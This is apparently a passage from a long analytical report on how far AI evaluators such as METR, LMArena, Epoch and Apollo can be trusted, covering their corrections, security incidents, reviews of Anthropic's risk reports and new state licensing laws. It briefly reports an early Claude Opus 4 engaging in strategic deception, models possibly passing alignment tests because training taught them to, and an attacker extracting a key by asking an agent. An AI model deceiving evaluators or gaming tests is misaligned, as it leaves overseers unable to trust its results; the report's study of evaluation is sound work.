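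One of the disagreements is smaller than it looks. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the Arena's data, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, which add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the luck from a score, but a developer that tests 27 versions also learns what Arena voters like, and fresh votes from the same kind of people won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model. That depends on whether the voters want what other users need. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted still included the finding about 27 private versions.

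The Arena has changed its rules. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, provides for a public list of retired models and a log, begun in July 2025, of changes to the method. The score of a privately tested model is preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that wants a score just before releasing a model must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. The Arena hasn't adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to publish every score, including private ones. Developers may still test several versions anonymously and withdraw them, but they can no longer stop the test of a model that is already public.

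### Corrections and updates at METR

METR often changes its published time horizons, but only some of the changes are corrections. The log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has 17 entries up to May 2026, and 15 of them add new models. A new model can raise the highest figure on the chart even if every earlier figure was right. A correction replaces a model's figure with the one METR would have published if it had done the work properly.

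The log has one clear correction, dated 3 March 2026, and it takes up a single line. METR (2026) explained it in a post 17 days later. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The calculation mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so a curve that is too flat falls to 50% at a longer task length and exaggerates the horizon. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR first published the method in March 2025, so the mistake probably stood for about a year.

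The correction of a fifth is small compared with the effect of some reasonable choices of method. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths might take off another 30% or so. METR published these effects in the same post as the correction. Most of them move the figure in the same direction, so they were more useful for readers to know about than the correction.

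A revision two months earlier is harder to classify. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228, partly to include more long tasks. It also made corrections, removing or changing tasks that had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on or had faulty scoring. The revision raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR published the old and new estimates side by side, so readers could see the combined effect of the changes, but not how much of it came from fixing bad tasks.

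METR also makes its analysis code and data public, and outsiders have used them to criticize its results from both sides. *How to game the METR plot* noted that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two lucky successes could change a model's horizon a lot. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measured models against how reliably people complete the same tasks and got a doubling time of 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. Neither critique shows that METR miscalculated, but both show how much the results depend on how the horizon is defined.

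METR revised its best-known finding about AI at work in a different way. In the first half of 2025, it ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers chose their own tasks and were then randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero (METR, 2026).

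METR told readers not to rely on the new numbers. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one never finished a task that had been randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger. It released the data from both trials and began to redesign the study.

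This was an admission that the method had stopped working, not a correction of the first trial, whose result may well have been right for the tools of early 2025. METR published the admission even though the first result had attracted a lot of attention. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and people. By May 2026, METR was also surveying technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). METR gave reasons to doubt those answers too. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered how far people's impressions had been from the measured results.

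### Two security incidents

An evaluator that handles developers' secrets implicitly claims that it can keep them. In February 2026, METR (2026) described its security controls, including a list of the only applications allowed to run on its computers. The next month, an attacker stole a key that gave access to AI models on METR's account.

METR (2026) published its account of the theft on 31 August. A researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login, and the attacker got the key, which worked only for public models, by asking an agent for it. Over three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use the models heavily. The credits were free, so METR received no bill and no spending limit stopped the attacker. Free credits therefore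 carry a risk unrelated to independence.

METR learned of the second fault in May from an independent security researcher, who found that a bug in a public METR website could expose unpublished test results. These included some results from sensitive models, which METR had put in the database by accident. METR took the service offline and paid the researcher a reward. Hackers were probing METR's systems at the time, and METR had already shut the service down once that month after a warning about them, but had switched it back on without noticing the bug. The hackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

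METR has since restricted where staff may put its credentials, separated its public websites from its internal systems and hired a security lead. Its account of the incidents is unusually frank about details that make METR look careless. But METR published it nearly four months after the second incident and about five months after the first, although it had alerted the developer whose key it lost while it was still responding to the incident. Several AI companies read the account before publication, and METR made minor wording changes at their request. That is reasonable when the text concerns their data, though it would be more useful to readers if METR showed what changed.

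In these cases, outsiders exposed the faults in evaluators' conduct, such as Epoch's silence about its sponsor and the Arena's private tests. The evaluators were better at finding faults in their own measurements. The sample is small and uneven, but the pattern makes sense because a researcher can find errors in a dataset without accusing a colleague. An evaluator's own list of corrections is therefore likely to be least complete where its independence is in question.

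### Whether anyone can score the record

Benchmark scores are the easiest findings to check. Epoch AI publishes the code for most of the benchmarks it runs and, for many of them, a log of everything the model wrote. But a second test doesn't always settle who is right. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of difficult science questions, while Epoch got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't confirm this, because developers often don't report theirs. A disagreement like this can be called an error only if both sides report exactly what they did.

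Secrecy also limits outside checks of FrontierMath. Most of its problems are kept private because models could otherwise learn the answers in training. Outsiders can rerun only the 12 published problems, and a model that solves half of all such problems could easily get anywhere from 3 to 9 of those right.

Epoch's newer benchmark mostly avoids this difficulty. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026, so no developer could have had the answers. A computer checks each proof, the code is public, and every model gets one attempt per problem with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for an official score of 3%. It solved five (7%) with larger budgets and repeated attempts, but Epoch reported that result separately. The official run cost roughly $20,000, so another laboratory could afford to repeat it.

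At the other extreme, events may never show whether an evaluator judged the risk of a catastrophe correctly. METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026 according to its list of publications, are judgements of this kind. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and another at 5%. The probability of ten years without a disaster is about 90% if the first is right and 60% if the second is. A reader who started out thinking the two equally likely to be right would, after ten years without a disaster, be only about 60% confident in the first.

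Cotra thinks this difficulty is more fundamental than a shortage of events. A model may do well on tests of its alignment because training taught it to pass them, and AI that improves itself could change the risk within months. Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could tell careful evaluators from lenient ones, which is almost impossible from a verdict alone.

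An evaluator's track record would then consist of how it reached its conclusions, since readers can't see whether the conclusions were right. That is better than nothing, but it's a weaker test than checking the conclusions themselves, because a careful argument can still be wrong and a field without settled methods has no settled way to grade arguments. Cotra offers METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as an example, while acknowledging that METR withheld its prompts and code. The approach also depends on what developers let evaluators publish, and Anthropic's redactions in November left readers much less to judge.

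Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that outside evaluations are useful now that developers have promised to let evaluators in. The distinction between access and evidence also matters when scoring an evaluator's track record. Access to a developer shows how much an evaluator could have learned, but not whether it drew the right conclusions, so a list of access agreements shouldn't count as part of that record.

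### What a scoreable record would need

To build a record that outsiders could score, an evaluator would start by making dated claims specific enough to be proven wrong. For example, it could forecast that for the next six months, no other tester will get a model to complete a named set of tasks. Smaller forecasts like this wouldn't prove that the evaluator's view of catastrophic risk is sound, but they would test some of the beliefs behind it.

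Each claim would also need a probability. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up conveyed its uncertainty fairly well, but nobody can say which result would count against the estimate. Readers could grade the probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. An evaluator gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes, so the measure rewards neither overconfidence nor excessive caution.

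An evaluator's list of claims has to be complete. METR warns readers not to treat its time horizons as a full record of the most capable models, and says it publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the figure. This is sensible, but outsiders can't tell an evaluation that METR never started from one that it dropped. Medical researchers address this problem by registering trials before starting them. An evaluator could also register its evaluations in advance, and could keep an unreleased model's name confidential until launch.

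Corrections need a separate page from new results. A useful entry would give the old figure, the new one, how long the error stood, who found it and which conclusions it affected. Epoch's changelog for FrontierMath includes some of these details. METR's one-line entry of 3 March includes almost none, although METR's later post supplies much of what was missing. Changes of method belong on the same page but need a different label, so that an evaluator that improves its tests every year doesn't look less reliable than one that never changes them. The experiments on admitting error suggest that such a page might slightly reduce trust in a new evaluator at first.

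Finally, outsiders would have to rerun a random sample of the findings, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Early results would be imprecise. If outsiders reran 20 findings and two failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Findings that rest on confidential evidence would stay in the list, marked as unchecked. Otherwise, an evaluator with 60 findings, 40 of them open to checking, could present a score for the 40 as if it covered all 60.

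## Whether developers, governments and the public accept the findings

An evaluator's authority depends on what other people do with its findings, so it could keep a complete record of its forecasts and corrections and still have no authority. A developer may change its plans, dispute the result or carry on as before. For example, in early November 2026, METR and Anthropic published their views on the same question within five days of each other.

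### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

The question was whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its safety policy for AI that accelerates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what two would have brought before. AI must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic counts a doubling that it expects as well as one it has observed.

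In August, Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by that date. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold.

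METR may not have changed Anthropic's mind. On 2 November, three days before METR published, Anthropic had already written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its reasoning also differed from METR's, which looked back at July. Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed in current ones. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July, so METR's claim was cautious from the start.

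Both organisations were also looking at much of the same internal data, which could have led them to similar views independently. And a company selling shares can be liable for leaving a material risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers may have influenced the announcement as much as METR did. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Anthropic would have made the announcement that month without METR's influence, and a 90% chance with it. Someone who thought influence was 50% likely should then raise that estimate only to 53% after seeing the announcement.

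METR may still have had an effect before it published anything. Its team had been questioning Anthropic's staff since August, which could have changed how the staff interpreted their own figures. On 2 November, Anthropic added a statement to its prospectus that it had failed to identify an acceleration until after it had happened. The addition fits METR's criticism of the August report and came four days after METR finished its work at the company, but the timing alone doesn't show that METR prompted it.

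Anthropic's public reply was friendly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. This is a limited form of acceptance, because Anthropic was already close to the conclusions it agreed with.

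### Findings that a developer didn't want

METR had been harder on an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It wrote that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the conclusion. The company had relied on an internal survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

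METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published two reviews, one of the original text and one that anticipated the changes. In the second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR still objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could automate research completely. By August, Anthropic was publishing an estimate of such an acceleration. This is somewhat better evidence of influence than the November sequence, because METR pointed out a specific gap and Anthropic later addressed it. But Anthropic's models had improved in the meantime, and the company had its own reasons to measure what they were doing.

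In October METR reviewed another part of the August report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic will evidently allow some criticism to be published, which is easier for the company than acting on it.

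A stronger test came in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research had tested an early version, found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and advised against deploying that version even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model. It released a later version, after changes that it said had largely dealt with the problem. Apollo's advice applied only to the early version, so we can't tell from this episode whether Anthropic would have withheld a finished model because of Apollo's advice.

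In September 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, rated the versions of Google's Gemini assistant for children and teenagers "high risk". Google disputed the assessment and said the testers seemed to have used features that weren't available to minors, though Google hadn't seen the questions they asked. It also admitted that some of Gemini's answers were not what it had intended, and said it had added safeguards. A developer can therefore reject a rating in public and still fix some of what the rater found, so the rater can have more influence than the developer's objections suggest.

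### Headlines and opinion polls

Journalists and commentators treated METR's November study as a starting point almost immediately. AP (2026) summarized it for general readers in one sentence, reporting that "an independent monitoring group" had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The sentence left out METR's view that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Reporters also covered doubts about the field. Five weeks earlier, Huo (2026) had told NPR's audience in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there were many questions about both the science and the evaluators' independence.

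Mowshowitz writes that the study moved many people towards expecting very powerful AI sooner. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the study's published text to conclude that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, which is more than her METR colleagues had claimed about July. She had no part in their study and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra then used the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as methods, so for AI to double overall progress by improving methods, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, researchers' effective labour must be multiplied by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine. She settled on roughly ten because new ideas get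 harder to find as research speeds up, and noted that Anthropic's staff had informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

People use a source of record in this way, taking its figure and building on it. Here the formula squares the speedup in methods, which magnifies any uncertainty in it. If methods improve only 1.3 times as fast, the formula gives a gain in labour of 1.7 times, and if they improve three times as fast, it gives nine. Cotra says her figure is very uncertain, but someone who repeats only the "ten" will unknowingly pass on a magnified version of METR's uncertainty.

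The public has expressed a view only about evaluators in general. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations and so have an interest in the answer, cite two polls. A 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that about nine in ten Americans supported guardrails for AI, and that 86% favoured making developers meet "independent safety standards" even if this slowed AI development. The other poll, from 2025, comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), the licensed bodies that would assess AI systems under the new laws. It found that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, 70% thought them "an important first step", and 56% were willing to entrust guardrails to "independent subject matter experts".

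Kalkar and colleagues give no sample sizes and quote only fragments of the questions. A random sample of 1,000 people would give each figure a margin of error of about three percentage points, so sample size probably matters less than wording. Quinnipiac's 86% measures support for standards, and someone could want strict standards but prefer a government inspector to enforce them. Fathom's 56% is about who should develop the guardrails, whereas an IVO would mostly test systems against criteria that someone else had set. Only Fathom's other two figures are about IVOs. Most respondents had probably never heard of an IVO until the pollster described it, and people readily approve of an impartial body of experts when they have only a description to judge.

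Kalkar and colleagues report no results about METR, Apollo or any other named evaluator. Most people would probably also say they like the idea of an accurate newspaper that its owner can't control, but disagree about whether The New York Times is one. A pollster could address the question more directly by showing randomly chosen groups the same finding, attributed to METR for one group, a government institute for another and the developer for a third, and asking how much they believed it.

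### Washington's doubts about METR

In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in September that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. Some officials there, and some AI executives, thought the existing safety and benchmarking groups, which include METR, were too close to the leading companies.

Critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long counted AI catastrophe among its main concerns. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

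METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano, the investigator's husband, joined the board after the investigation had ended. Neither point addresses the charge about effective altruism. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. That is true and explains the ties, but the ties could still do harm. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers who share friends and ideas could form an ideological "monoculture".

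If the two criticisms are right, METR's ties to effective altruism would lead it to exaggerate danger, while its ties to the companies would lead it to play danger down. Both criticisms could be true on different subjects, but a critic who makes both can explain away any result. Such a critic could use METR's review of the August report either way, since METR found the risk low but also thought Anthropic might have missed its own warning sign. A fair critic would have to say beforehand whether a particular finding was likely to overstate or understate the danger, and then look for that error.

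Washington's alternatives also have problems. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. The companies would have the expertise, but also a strong reason to find fault or to learn a rival's secrets. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. His reputation alone might command respect, but he earned it in a different field, and skill at programming is a poor guide to skill at detecting deception in a model. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance, and not, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. He has a service to sell, but the criticism seems sound.

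### State institutes and the governments that own them

A government that distrusts private evaluators can use its own. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon set up one in its Department of Commerce. New governments later renamed both. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not deal with freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The commerce secretary presented this as a break with people who, he said, had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

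Each new government changed its institute's purpose within eight months of taking office. These changes don't prove that the institutes' tests got worse, and a focus on security may even have improved some of them. But both institutes began as part of a government department, with nothing like The Guardian's trustees between them and the politicians in charge, so they had official status without what newspapers call editorial independence.

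One of CAISI's best-known early findings also suited the government. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The finding may well have been right, and other researchers could test much of it because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. But an American agency risks little by criticising a Chinese product. A report that an important American model was unsafe, published against the administration's wishes, would be much better evidence of independence.

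Political change can also affect private evaluators through the same institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors, so a minister who cut the institute's grants could weaken METR too. CAISI could become even more important to private evaluators, because some members of Congress want it to help decide who may evaluate AI systems.

### What the new laws require

American states have started to give evaluators official status. The table follows the account in Kalkar and colleagues of three laws and two bills.

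| Measure | Status | What the evaluator must show | Who has to use one |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Expertise, independence and documented methods, to a state agency | Nobody |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Expert leadership; the state picks up to five and sets the risk standards | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Competence, and financial independence from frontier companies | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
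| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Independence from the AI industry and rigorous methods | Nobody |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress, July 2026 | A licence through the Department of Commerce | Very large frontier developers, every six months |

Under California's law, an organisation that wants to call itself an IVO needs the state's designation by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. According to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026), the governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require developers to accept embedded evaluators and whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

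Illinois did nearly the reverse by creating customers for auditors, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that decides which auditors qualify. If developers pick their own, the arrangement will closely resemble the one in Gujarat, where the law required an audit and the plants chose the auditor. The term "financially independent" could exclude the worst conflicts of interest, but it is hard to apply when somebody has to pay for the audit. A strict reading would rule out an auditor that depends on the developer's fees, while a loose one might rule out only an auditor that owns shares in the developer.

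Connecticut encourages companies to take part by letting those that pass use the verification as supporting evidence if someone sues them. This makes a favourable report more valuable and gives companies more reason to look for a lenient verifier. But the person suing has a strong reason to show that the verification was careless, and may have lawyers and expert witnesses to help. Few AI evaluations now get such hostile scrutiny. If cases reach trial, Connecticut's courts could test verifiers more thoroughly than the agency that selected them did.

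Developers also have a say in what the laws cover. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic put to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. This high threshold keeps officials from interfering over small matters, but it also means the government could take no action when a licensed evaluator accurately reports a serious fault.

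### Whether a licence would build a reputation or replace it

An official licence could help a good evaluator build a reputation, mainly by giving it regular work that a developer can't cancel. METR depends on Anthropic's willingness to let it in. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, each developer would have to admit a licensed evaluator twice a year, though the developer might be able to choose a different evaluator next time. An evaluator that assessed two developers would produce four reports a year. If each report contained several claims that others could check, the evaluator could build up a useful record within a few years.

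Whether developers, governments and the public accept an evaluator's findings depends on what the evaluator gets to see. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a neutral authority make binding decisions when a developer refuses a request for information. They also want an evaluator to be able to conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, so that a developer gains nothing by holding evidence back. An evaluator would probably earn more respect by publishing that conclusion about an important customer than by publishing several reports that found no problems.

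For other evaluators, a licence could replace a reputation. Developers that only need to satisfy Illinois law have no reason to pay extra for an auditor whom sceptics trust. A regulator may also stop asking who did the work once every report comes from an approved body. A minimum standard does remove the worst auditors, but a reader who sees only that an evaluator has a licence can't tell whether it is excellent or barely good enough.

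The worst outcome is that a licence protects an evaluator nobody trusts any more, as official recognition did for the rating agencies. In the earlier example of a regulatory licence, an evaluator stood to gain 20 from a lenient report, with a 50% chance of exposure. A rule guaranteed 8 of the 10 it earned each year, so exposure cost it too little to keep it honest. If the state withdrew the licence, and the guaranteed income with it, after at least about 31% of exposures, honesty would again be more profitable than leniency.

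Lawmakers can therefore prevent much of the harm by making licences easy to lose for bad work. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, partly works against this. It would have CAISI license IVOs and protect them from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, because a developer with a large legal budget could otherwise silence an evaluator with lawsuits. But the draft would also protect careless evaluators, and carelessness is more likely than wilful misconduct.

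Governments could also withdraw a licence to punish an evaluator for telling the truth. Suppose the state always withdraws the licence when it discovers a lenient report, but may also withdraw it after an honest report that embarrasses someone important. With the same numbers, the lenient report becomes the better choice for the evaluator once the chance of being punished for honesty exceeds about 35%. An administration that already thinks METR is too close to effective altruists might act on a report that was only mildly embarrassing. Under Ohio's bill, the attorney general, an elected politician, would issue the licences, and an evaluator could lose its licence if its independence had been compromised or its methods had become obsolete.
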